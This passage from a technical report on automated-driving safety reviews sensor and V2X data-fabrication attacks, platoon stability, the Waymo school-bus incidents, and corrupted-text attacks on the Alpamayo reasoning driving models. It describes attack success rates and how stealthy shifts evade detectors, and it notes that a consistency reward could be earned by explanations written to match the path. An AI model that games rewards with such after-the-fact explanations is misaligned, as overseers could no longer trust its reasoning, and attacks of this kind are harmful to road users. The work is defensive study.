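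This can happen even if the system is stable both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The proof uses two systems that the learner can't reliably distinguish using the recorded data. Each has its own expert, whose actions keep that system stable but would destabilise the other. Any policy the learner chooses to imitate the recordings makes small errors grow in one of the two systems.

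The result assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions and learns only from recordings. It also assumes that the learner's policy is smooth, uses only the current state, and adds the same amount of randomness everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner could avoid the problem by using knowledge of how the system responds. Engineers know fairly well how a car responds to steering, but it is much harder to know how other drivers will respond.

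They also found ways around this result. Simple imitation can work if the recordings cover a wide enough range of states, which is a reason to include recoveries from off-centre positions in driving data. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually refining random noise, can also help, as can action chunking, in which the model commits to several actions at once.

In a simulation of a deliberately difficult system, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than plain imitation, and carrying out actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the error further. On the road, however, chunking could delay the response to a new hazard. At ten actions per second, a chunk of eight lasts 0.8 seconds, and a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s covers 12 m in that time. If the system is unstable without control, the error of any method that learns only from recordings grows exponentially in the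 worst case.

### Closed-loop tests of end-to-end models

Sahu and colleagues tested Interfuser and another end-to-end model, Transfuser, on a simulated 1,130 m route with dense traffic. They distorted the camera images and left the other sensors unchanged. One attack imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser.

The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each collision or traffic violation.

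| Camera frames blurred | Transfuser score | Transfuser's average distance from lane centre | Interfuser score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.23 m | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 0.22 m | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 0.13 m | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.47 m | 1.5 |

The simulation ran at 20 frames a second, so blurring every eleventh frame distorted the input about twice a second. Transfuser still completed the route, and its score of 36 matches two collisions with other vehicles, each with a penalty factor of 0.6. Its average distance from the lane centre hardly changed, so a test of lane keeping alone would have missed the problem.

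Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's generally smaller losses to its safety controller, a simple kind of safety envelope. But the controller helped little when every frame was blurred.

Other results were less consistent. When strong electromagnetic interference put coloured stripes across every camera frame, Transfuser completed less than 1% of the route. It got a perfect score with stripes on every fourth frame, but only 21.6 with stripes on every eleventh. Interfuser did better under some attacks than under none. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on whether the stripes cover something important, but chance differences between runs could also explain it. They used only one route, and their main results give no averages over repeated runs. The results show that occasional distortions can cause severe failures, but they don't reliably rank the attacks.

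The behavior of other vehicles can also expose weaknesses, even when sensor data is unaltered. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested the end-to-end models UniAD and VAD among simulated vehicles that behaved adversarially, and both performed notably worse than in steady traffic. Models that reason in language are also vulnerable in closed-loop tests. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reported path-manipulation success rates of 72% and 48% for two versions of one such model.

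### Why open-loop scores can mislead

Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested a simple end-to-end model that steered their car using camera images. They first altered recorded images and measured how much the model's steering changed (the open-loop test), then made the same alterations while the car was driving. The table gives the largest average squared steering error at any alteration strength in the open-loop test, and the road result at the greatest strength.

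| Change to the images | Open-loop error | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated raindrops | 1.88 | Completed the route |
| Histogram equalisation, which changes contrast | 1.30 | Completed the route with jerky steering |
| JPEG compression | 0.73 | Steered too far in a turn |
| Pixelation | 0.39 | Steered too far after 72% of the route |
| High-pass filter, which emphasises edges | 0.10 | Collided after 96% of the route |

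The car finished under the two alterations with the largest errors in the table but failed under those with smaller errors. Part of the reason may be that squared error ignores direction. In the feedback equation with a = 0.9, an error of 0.05 m to the left at every step moves the vehicle 0.5 m off its path. If the error alternates between left and right, the vehicle ends up swinging less than 0.03 m to either side. The average squared error per step is the same in both cases, but the deviation is 19 times as large in the first.

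An average also doesn't show when an error occurs. A brief steering error may do little harm on a straight, empty road but cause a collision beside a parked car. All but one of the camera alterations changed the steering-wheel angle by more than 60 degrees at some point in the recording. The open-loop test couldn't show whether the car would have recovered.

The lidar tests also showed that preserving more detections did not always make driving safer. Randomly thinning the points left 64.7% of the original detections in the worst case, and removing whole laser beams left 64.6%. The car completed the route with the points thinned at the strongest setting, but missing beams caused collisions. Adding uniform noise preserved at least 90% of detections, yet one run ended in a collision after 10% of the route.

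Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that open-loop scores alone can't identify the most harmful distortions. If engineers road-tested only the distortions with the worst scores, they could miss serious failures. The study covered one street at low speed, and the model controlled only the steering. The researchers also left out some of the most damaging lidar distortions because their software couldn't apply them fast enough during a drive.

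They then trained the steering model further on a mixture of original and altered images. This made it more robust to real rain and glare without making it worse in normal conditions, though they tested each condition in only three runs.

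## False or mistaken messages from outside the vehicle

An automated vehicle can also receive wrong information from outside. Its sensors can't detect what is behind a lorry or around a corner, so some vehicles also use information sent by radio. Nearby vehicles can broadcast their position, speed and heading several times a second, and warn of hazards such as hard braking. Traffic signals can transmit their current colour and the time until it changes. In experimental systems, vehicles share lidar data, and some driverless taxis can send remote staff a request for help interpreting a scene.

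Messages from outside the vehicle are most useful when the ego vehicle can't observe what they report, which is also when it can't check them. If a car reports hard braking 200 m ahead around a bend, the ego vehicle must either slow down because of the message or wait until its own sensors can detect the danger.

### What a signature proves

Under the main V2X standards, the sender's equipment calculates a cryptographic signature from each message and a secret key. The receiver checks the signature with a matching public key that a trusted authority has certified. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the content is true. If a car's localisation is wrong by 3 m, the car signs the wrong position and every receiver accepts the signature.

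Digital signatures don't stop a dishonest participant from sending false data. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) note that an attacker who controls a vehicle can change its data before the software puts it into a protected message. Secure hardware could stop the owner from tampering with the software, but the researchers consider it difficult to deploy. It also wouldn't help if someone had made the sensors produce false readings.

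Vehicles that receive messages need misbehaviour detection, which tests whether a message is plausible. If a car reports two positions 10 m apart within 0.1 s, it would have to be travelling at 100 m/s, so at least one position is probably wrong. Software can also check whether two cars report the same position, or compare a reported car with what the receiving vehicle's own sensors detect. An attacker who reports a false but smooth, realistic path can pass the speed check.

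Majority voting among vehicles has weaknesses too. To protect drivers' privacy, a vehicle may hold several valid certificates at once, which could let one attacker appear to be several vehicles. Zhang, Jin and colleagues note that an attacker can also send false data to a single victim, so the other vehicles have no reason to vote against it. An authority can revoke an attacker's certificates, but only after someone has detected and reported the false messages.

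### How vehicles share what they see

In shared perception, each vehicle scans its surroundings about ten times a second and sends the data to other vehicles with its position and heading. The receiving vehicle uses the sender's position and heading to place the data in its own view of the scene, corrects for any delay, and merges the data with its own. Its tracking, prediction and planning software then use the combined data.

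Vehicles can share three kinds of data. Raw lidar points preserve the most detail but require a lot of bandwidth. Lists of detected objects are small but leave out weak evidence that another vehicle's data might have confirmed. Many recent systems instead share feature maps, which are grids of numbers from partway through the detection network. Each cell describes a small area of the road.

Errors can also arise without an attack. Even if both vehicles' lidars work perfectly, an error in the sender's heading or an uncorrected delay shifts the reported positions of objects, just as the ego vehicle's own heading and timing errors do. Zhang, Jin and colleagues trained their detection models with position errors of up to 0.2 m and heading errors of up to 0.2° so that the models could tolerate small misalignments.

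### Adding and removing cars

Zhang, Jin and colleagues studied an attacker who takes part in shared perception and tries to make a car appear or disappear at a chosen place. When vehicles share raw lidar points, the attacker calculates where a real lidar's beams would have hit a false object and moves the points there. The false data matches the geometry of a real scan, which makes it harder to detect. When vehicles share feature maps, the attacker alters the numbers for one small area, using a copy of the detection network to find changes that will affect the result.

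The attacker has to send the false data before the victim merges the scans, without waiting to see what the other vehicles report. The researchers therefore prepared each change from the previous scan and adjusted it for movement over the next 0.1 s.

The tests covered 300 simulated scenarios for adding a car and 300 for removing one, each with three to five connected vehicles and a target within 30 m of the victim.

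| Data shared | False car added | Real car removed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Lists of objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

When vehicles share lists of detected objects, an attacker can easily add a fake car by reporting one, but removing a real car is very hard because an honest vehicle's report of it stays on the list. When vehicles share feature maps instead, the detection network combines the maps before deciding what is there, so false features can outweigh honest ones. Sharing feature maps may help vehicles find more real objects in normal use, but it may also let one participant hide an object that others can see.

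The success criteria were generous. A false car counted as a success if the detected box overlapped the chosen area at all, and a removal counted if no detected box overlapped the real car. Ordinary timing and position errors had little effect on the attacks. Randomly dropping 10% of the messages reduced success rates by 10–20%, partly because some of the attacker's messages were lost.

The researchers also recorded data from three real cars at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, and replayed it with Baidu's Apollo software. In one scenario, the victim car was turning right on a green light. Over five seconds, the attack on raw points created a false moving car in 76% of scans, and Apollo stopped to give way. In another, the victim car was pulling out of a parking space as a car approached from behind. The attack hid the approaching car for 45 scans. It failed in the last five, about half a second,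 but by then Apollo could no longer avoid a collision in the replay.

### Checking one vehicle's view against another's

Zhang, Jin and colleagues developed a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD). Each vehicle divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas and shares the resulting map, which is about 10 KB. The ego vehicle first looks for areas marked free on one map and occupied on another. It then merges the maps, prioritising its own, and compares the result with the detected objects. A car detected in a free area may not exist, and an occupied area with no detected object may contain a hidden one.

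The study's abstract reports that CAD detects 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but the detailed results for individual attacks range from 81% to 84%. Detection also depends heavily on timing. With simulated delays and no correction for movement between scans, CAD detected only 35% of false objects and 15% of missing ones, counting ordinary perception errors as well as attacks. Correcting for movement raised these figures to 60% and 40%.

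CAD can work only if an honest vehicle can see the affected area. In the simulated scenarios, honest vehicles' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 m of the victim and 95.6% within 30 m, but coverage might be lower on roads with few connected vehicles. Even when CAD detects that two maps conflict, it may not identify which one is wrong.

### Small shifts that pass the checks

Later attacks tried to avoid detection by placing false objects where the victim couldn't see. These objects tend to be too far away to affect the victim's driving. In one example in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), the nearest was more than 20 m away. The paper's own attack instead slightly shifts the reported position of a real car near the victim.

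The defence CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 m². If an attack shifts a 4 m long car sideways by 0.5 m, the false box covers only about 2 m² of road that should be free, which is below this threshold. Other defences compare whole feature maps, but the attack may change only about 50 of 140,000 cells. One such defence gave the attacker an average trust score of 0.509 without the attack and 0.494 with it, a difference too small to have much effect.

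The researchers limited the shift to 0.5 m in each of three consecutive scans. Tracking turned these shifts into a position error of about 1.4 m, and prediction increased it to an average of about 3–5 m along the forecast path. This is the same process as in tracker hijacking, but here the false positions arrive in a message.

The effect on the forecast varied widely. Zhang, Zhang and Mao counted a case as dangerous if the other car's predicted path came within 3 m of the victim. In 102 simulated scenarios, 38–50% of cases were counted as dangerous when the attacker used a different prediction model from the victim's, depending on the detection model. In 45 scenarios recorded on real roads, only 7–11% were, across all versions of the attack. Even in simulation, the median closest distance fell only from about 4.6 m to between 3.7 and 4.4 m.

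They then ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA driving simulator. Making a car in the next lane appear to move into the victim's lane caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 cases and reduced the victim's speed by an average of 11.7 km/h. Making a stopped car appear to be out of the way delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst of these, the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h 0.1 s before impact, when it was about 0.6 m away. The attacker was the only other vehicle sharing data, so no honest participant could contradict it.

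Existing defences detected at most 13% of the attacks in the recorded and simulated scenarios. Zhang, Zhang and Mao proposed PoseGuard, which compares the features only around objects that could affect the victim's path. Their attack usually makes its false features two or three times stronger than normal to outweigh genuine data, and this difference is easier to detect when the comparison covers a small area. PoseGuard detected 58–84% of attacks in the simulated scenarios and about half in the real-road recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

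A 5% false-alarm rate would be too high for a vehicle to brake at every alarm. If the software checked one nearby car ten times a second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. PoseGuard reduces this problem by first checking whether the shared result disagrees with the ego vehicle's own detection. An attacker could evade PoseGuard by not strengthening the false features, but the attack would succeed less often.

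### False reports to a traffic signal

A false message can also affect traffic through the signals that control it. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examines a signal-control system, sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, that sets green times from the positions and speeds that cars broadcast.

A single attacker could disrupt a traffic-light system that uses radio messages from cars by reporting a false arrival time or position. If a car seems to be arriving late, the system may hold a green light for it while others wait. Where many cars lack radios, the system also has to estimate how many are in a queue, and a false report of one stopped car far from the junction can make the queue seem much longer than it is.

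In simulations, these reports could make traffic flow 23.4% worse than without the system. During the worst congestion, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute. The study measured delay rather than collisions, so an automated vehicle could drive safely and still arrive late.

### How an error grows along a platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another closely under automatic control. When the leader slows down briefly, each follower responds to the vehicle in front of it. If each follower changes its speed by 10% more than the vehicle ahead, a 1 m/s change by the leader grows to about 2.6 m/s at the tenth follower (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

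A platoon is string stable if a disturbance, slow or fast, doesn't grow as it passes from vehicle to vehicle. A platoon can lack string stability even if each vehicle is stable on its own.

The distance between vehicles has a large effect. Suppose each follower uses only its own sensors and sets its acceleration like this:

acceleration = k₁·(gap − desired gap) + k₂·(speed of vehicle ahead − own speed)

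The desired gap is a fixed distance plus h·v, where v is the follower's speed and h is a time gap. If the brakes and engine respond immediately, the platoon is string stable when

k₁·h² + 2·k₂·h ≥ 2

With h = 0, the left side is zero, so no choice of k₁ and k₂ can satisfy the condition. The table shows the frequency at which disturbances grow most for k₁ = 0.25 and k₂ = 1.0, with distances in metres and time in seconds.

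| Time gap h | Extra distance at 15 m/s | Increase per vehicle | Increase after ten vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 1.15 times | 4.2 times |
| 0.23 s | 3.5 m | 1.10 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 1.05 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 s | 13.5 m | None | None |

With h = 0, the disturbance that grows most is a slow change in speed that repeats about every 18 seconds. Brakes and engines take time to respond, so a real platoon would need a longer time gap than the table suggests.

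Radio messages allow shorter gaps. If each vehicle transmits its acceleration and its follower immediately copies it, the disturbance doesn't grow even with h = 0. But the followers then depend on the messages. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at a constant speed but transmits a false acceleration of 0.5 m/s², a follower that relies only on the message will speed up by 0.5 m/s every second. A follower that also uses its own sensors, as in the formula, will settle 2 m too close (0.5/0.25), where the correction for the gap cancels the false acceleration.

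On-board sensing limits the error, but an error of 2 m may be too large if the fixed gap is only 5 m. If the messages stop, the vehicles in this example need a time gap of at least 0.9 s to remain string stable.

### A remote assistant's wrong answer

A mistaken message can also come from a remote assistant, a person at a distant site who gives a driverless vehicle information or advice. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, after receiving such a message.

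NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, the bus stopped in the right westbound lane of a road with two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

The Waymo vehicle, which had nobody inside, approached the school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and there was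 no crash.

The agent's "No" was genuine but wrong, so checking who sent it would not have prevented the error. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or explained why the agent answered "No". The question asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" to either part would give the same reply.

A vehicle's software can weigh an answer against what its own sensors detect. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 80%, and remote agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

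0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 17%

This would be a high risk near children crossing a road. A second "No" from an agent who judged the scene independently would reduce it to about 1%. The reduction would be smaller if both agents saw the same unclear image, because they might make the same mistake. These figures are only an example, and the NTSB's findings do not include how Waymo's software weighed the answer.

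### School-bus incidents with other causes

Waymo vehicles had passed stopped school buses before the January incident, and at least some of those cases had a different cause. In one of these, on 22 September 2025, a vehicle in Atlanta approached the right side of a bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the vehicle stopped, drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

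Waymo traced one cause to its prediction software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December, its vehicles had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the vehicles predicted other road users' intentions. Some vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then wrongly determined that they were blocking it and drove on to clear its path.

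In these cases, a feature meant to help buses overrode the rule to stop for them. Waymo's fix prioritized staying stopped while a bus had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The company installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions from it.

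The fault may not explain every incident in that period. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, a count that begins before the faulty release. In a letter to Waymo, Austin's school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a vehicle passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

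Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those vehicles may not have received the fix yet, since installation continued until 17 November. But the district told CBS News that Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district also said Waymo had refused its request to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses.

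On 3 December 2025, before the January incident, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* to explain the role of remote staff and the criteria for deciding whether a vehicle could pass a stopped bus. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March. Neither of these two incidents has been shown to result from a wrong answer from remote staff.

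On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the 2025 fix was adequate and why vehicles continued to pass stopped buses. NHTSA says most of the incidents identified in its original investigation occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. It gives no rate per mile or per encounter with a bus, so this doesn't show that the fix made the problem worse. In the January incident, the vehicle stopped correctly but passed the bus after the agent answered, which shows one way a vehicle could still pass a bus after the update.

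The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That suggests progress, but someone has to record and report a violation before a citation is issued, so the lack of citations doesn't prove that the violations have stopped.

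## Driving models that reason in language

Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) write a short explanation before they produce a path. A model might write that it will slow down to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, and then plan a path along which the car slows down. If the explanation determines the path, engineers can improve the driving by improving the reasoning, and they can read the explanation to learn why the car braked. But an error in the explanation could then also make the car drive wrongly. Much of the evidence comes from Alpamayo, a family of models that the chip company NVIDIA has made public.

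### How Alpamayo plans a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first version, describes a model that takes in images from several cameras, the ego vehicle's recent motion, and optional text such as a navigation instruction. The software converts all of these into tokens, the units a language model processes. An image of 448 × 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. A vision-language model then writes the explanation, called a reasoning trace, one token at a time.

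NVIDIA trained the model on reasoning traces with a fixed structure. Each trace contains at most one decision about speed, such as yielding, and at most one about steering, such as changing lanes. It then gives the causes, using only what the cameras had recorded by the time of the decision. Older datasets often contained vague advice to be cautious, which didn't correspond to any particular path.

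A separate decoder produces the path. It starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps, using the images, the motion history and the reasoning trace. The result is an acceleration a and a curvature for each of 64 intervals of 0.1 s, or 6.4 s in all. The software then works out the speed at each step and adds up the distances:

new v = v + a·Δt

The path therefore depends on both the starting speed and the decoder's output. If the software's starting speed is 1 m/s too high, the path becomes 6.4 m longer unless the accelerations compensate.

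NVIDIA argues that the decisions in the trace should "directly condition or control" the path. The design makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the decoder also has the images and the motion history and could rely on those instead. NVIDIA found that ordinary training could produce traces that cited things not in the scene or contradicted the path. It therefore added reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the behaviour in the trace matched both the speed and the steering of the path, and 0 otherwise. This stage also rewarded good reasoning and good paths, and after it, consistency between trace and path improved by 37%.

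*Alpamayo-R1* also reports that the reasoning model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These gains suggest that reasoning helps, but they don't show how. Training on explanations might teach the model to pick out the important parts of a scene even if the trace has little influence on the path during a drive. The consistency reward doesn't rule this out, since a model could earn it by choosing a path from the speed history and writing an explanation to match.

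### Corrupted text

*ReasonBreak* tested whether typo-like errors in the text input could change a driving model's reasoning and path. The researchers changed capital letters, scrambled words and altered characters, but kept the intended meaning and left the images and motion data unchanged. They tested Alpamayo 1, which had only supervised training, and Alpamayo 1.5, which adds reinforcement learning.

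The open-loop test used up to 100 corrupted versions of the text on each of 195 recorded scenes. An attack on the path succeeded if any version raised the average path error by more than 1 m. This happened in 33.6% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 11.5% for Alpamayo 1.5. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 took about 19 attempts on average. If every scene had been equally vulnerable, the average would have been about 47, so some scenes were probably much easier to disrupt than others.

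The closed-loop test used 50 simulated clips. Each time the model planned, the researchers applied one random corruption to the text, without any search. They measured how far the vehicle strayed from the original recorded drive, then subtracted the deviation that occurred without corruption. An attack counted as successful if the extra deviation stayed above 0.5 m for at least four steps in a row.

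| Extra deviation required | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| 1 m | 58% | 34% |
| 2 m | 44% | 26% |
| 3 m | 32% | 20% |

The rates of 72% and 48% therefore include some small changes. The deviation can be along the road as well as sideways, and a car at 15 m/s covers 0.5 m in 33 ms. Two uncorrupted runs can also differ by chance, and subtracting one of them doesn't remove that randomness. A deviation of 3 m is harder to dismiss because it could put the car in another lane or use up most of a stopping margin.

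The effects on safety were mixed. In the open-loop test, successful attacks on Alpamayo 1's path raised the share of planned collisions from 9.8% to 15.6%. For Alpamayo 1.5, the share rose from zero to 10.7%, but the attack had succeeded in only about 22 scenes. In closed-loop simulation, successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added three or four collisions. For both models, wrong-lane and off-road events began 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier on average. Some corrupted runs of Alpamayo 1.5 left the road less often than the originals, because the model already left the road frequently without an attack.

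### A weak link between the trace and the path

To measure changes in the reasoning, *ReasonBreak* used a language model to divide each trace into four parts: the important object, its relation to the ego vehicle, the risk and the planned action. In the open-loop test, corrupted text substantially changed these parts in 76–89% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 42–63% for Alpamayo 1.5. The closed-loop rates are less certain. For Alpamayo 1, the main text gives 48–62%, while an appendix gives 78–90% with the study's default four-step rule.

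The researchers found only a weak correlation between how much the trace changed and how much the path changed. If the trace controlled the path, large changes in the two should usually occur together. Instead, many traces changed while the path stayed almost the same, and some paths changed a great deal with little change in the trace. The four parts of the trace correlated strongly with one another, so the trace stayed coherent even when it no longer matched the driving.

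Alpamayo 1's open-loop collision rate fell by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points when attacks on its reasoning succeeded. Alpamayo 1.5's rate stayed the same or rose by up to 1.4 points. A false explanation therefore seems to be a poor predictor of a dangerous path, although a small deviation can still grow in closed-loop driving.

The researchers also tried correctly spelled but malicious instructions, which had little effect on either model. The average path error was 0.84–0.88 m, compared with 0.93 m for a neutral instruction. With typing errors, the researchers could try 100 corrupted versions and count the attack as successful if one worked, so these results don't show that typing errors are more dangerous than malicious instructions. In a fairer comparison, they applied the same corruptions to malicious and neutral text. The attack on Alpamayo 1's path then succeeded in 35% of cases with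 malicious text and 33.6% with neutral text, so the malicious content added little.

### Longer reasoning and later braking

*ReasonBreak* found that the delay rose linearly with the number of tokens in the trace. In the open-loop test, the search found a corruption that at least doubled the length of the trace in 25% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 10% for Alpamayo 1.5. It found one that made the model write no trace in 5% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 9% for Alpamayo 1.5.

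*Alpamayo-R1* reports a total delay of 99 ms in road tests. Writing the trace takes only part of that time, so doubling its length would add less than 99 ms. But in the earlier braking example, a delay of about 99 ms left the ego vehicle moving at 4.2 m/s at the point where it should have stopped.

Random corruption in closed-loop driving had a smaller effect on the length of the reasoning trace. The attack succeeded in 8% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 20% for Alpamayo 1.5, using a lower threshold for success of 25% extra tokens for four steps in a row. The lengthening was usually brief, and no run lost its trace entirely. Capping the number of tokens would limit the delay, but the model would then have to plan from an unfinished explanation.

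### Cleaning up the text

Text normalisation converts the input to a standard form before the model receives it. The version in *ReasonBreak* puts everything in lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and replaces misspelled words with the closest match from a small vocabulary. It then restores basic formatting. Its fixed rules always give the same output for the same input and add almost no delay. On Alpamayo 1, normalisation cut the success rate for changing the overall reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%.

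The normaliser works only if the error is a misspelling of a word in the vocabulary. If a speech recogniser transcribes "left" as "right", the normaliser leaves the word unchanged because it is spelled correctly. The car may then turn safely but in the wrong direction, which is misaligned rather than unsafe behaviour. Removing punctuation could also turn "1.5 km" into "15 km" unless the software handles numbers separately. The researchers say their normaliser doesn't address attackers who adapt to it, changes in meaning, or attacks through images.

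Attacks also succeed less often when the text is shorter. The main tests used 29 tokens, the models' default length. Attacks on Alpamayo 1's path succeeded in 15% of cases with 12 tokens and 53% with 51. A developer can store a fixed prompt inside the vehicle, where speech recognition can't alter it. Navigation commands are probably more exposed because they change with each trip. Corrupting them changed Alpamayo 1.5's path in 12.4% of cases, about the same rate as corrupting the main text.

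### Attacks through images and signs

Misleading words on a sign or the back of a lorry reach a VLA through its cameras, so a text normaliser never processes them. An attacker could use this route without access to the vehicle's software. A model that can read signs might treat the words as a traffic instruction, or it might include them in its trace without changing the path. *ReasonBreak* tested clean malicious prompts and corrupted ones but never altered the images, so it can't show which is more likely.

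The closest evidence on visual attacks against reasoning comes from robot arms. *ReasonBreak* reports that TRAP, a 2026 project, used adversarial patches to manipulate a robot model's reasoning, which could influence its later actions. But TRAP's attacker had full knowledge of the model, while *ReasonBreak*'s could only submit inputs and observe the results. A robot's actions may also depend more on its reasoning than Alpamayo's do.

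In 2025, Wang and colleagues developed an attack on driving models that use language, and it doesn't require access to a model's internal workings. ICR-Drive, a 2026 study by Hamid, Cui and Liang, tests how such models respond to altered instructions. *ReasonBreak* points out that this earlier work did not examine models that produce both a reasoning trace and a path. So a high success rate in changing a model's answers or decisions wouldn't show that a false sign changes the path of a model like Alpamayo.

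### Detecting an obstacle without braking for it

A reasoning model can also drive into an obstacle when all its inputs are correct. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. They paired each scene with an otherwise identical one without the obstacle, so any difference in the planned path came from the obstacle.

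The model produced six possible paths for each scene, and 58.1% of the paths entered the space the obstacle occupied. At six new sites, the figure was 65.0%. The obstacles were 8–30 m away, and the closest ones left too little room to stop. The researchers' later tests suggest that about a quarter of the intrusions at the original sites were unavoidable for this reason.

To test whether the model had missed the obstacles, the researchers trained a linear decoder on the model's internal representations of the images. The decoder scored a scene with an obstacle higher than an empty one 99.8% of the time. The representations therefore contained the information, though this doesn't prove that the model used it. Most paths at 8 m did slow almost to a stop, but too late.

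The failure persisted in closed-loop simulation, where the model could replan as it drove. In 24 scenes, the researchers placed a stationary car 40 m ahead in the ego vehicle's lane. The share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five. The ego vehicle could have stopped by braking gently, at 1.4 m/s² or less.

Placing a car in a recorded scene might create an unnatural image, so the researchers also ran a test in which a car already in the recording stopped along its original route. In 24 scenes where the ego vehicle had to brake to avoid the stopped car, the model slowed by about 2 m/s compared with a normal run, but still hit the car in 13. It had no such collisions when the other car kept moving.

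### Why the speed history dominates

Cercola and colleagues then removed one input at a time from 120 recorded clips and measured how far the planned path moved. Removing the motion history changed the distance travelled along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. In a separate set of 120 clips with roadworks, crowds and unusual traffic, the ratio was about 12. Relative to the motion history, the cameras had much more influence on steering than on distance. These ratios come from removing an input completely, so a 1% speed error doesn't necessarily matter 12 times as much as a 1% change in an image.

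They also compared planned paths with obstacle distances at 273 moments from real drives. The planned distance had a correlation of 0.65 with the ego vehicle's speed but only 0.01 with the distance to the obstacle. This is weaker evidence than the simulated collisions, because most of the obstacles were cars parked at the kerb that the ego vehicle didn't need to brake for, so a good driver would mostly ignore their distance too.

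Recorded drives can teach a model to rely on speed because traffic usually continues much as it was a moment ago. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that 73.9% of the nuScenes dataset was straight driving. A small network that used only the ego vehicle's motion and a driving command matched leading end-to-end models on the usual open-loop scores. Human drivers also tend to slow well before an obstacle, so recordings rarely show a car still approaching one at speed.

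A model can therefore score well on recordings and still fail when it has to depart from the pattern. Cercola and colleagues found a gap like Alpamayo's in Senna, a model that describes its driving decisions in words. Senna chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not there was a stopped vehicle ahead, even though it often mentioned the vehicle. But changing the reported speed changed how often it braked.

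### Guiding the path to a stop

Cercola and colleagues tried to correct the path without retraining the model. Their method, called guidance, adds a penalty E that grows as a path extends beyond a safe stopping point. At each of the decoder's refinement steps, the software also moves the path x in the direction that reduces the penalty:

new x = x + Δt·u − η·∇E(x)

Here u is the decoder's own correction, Δt is the size of a refinement step, ∇E is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and η sets the strength of the guidance. The stopping point is the distance to the obstacle's centre minus the sum of half the obstacle's length, the length of the ego vehicle ahead of its reference point, and a safety buffer. For example, with values of 20, 2, 4 and 2 m, the path should end after 12 m.

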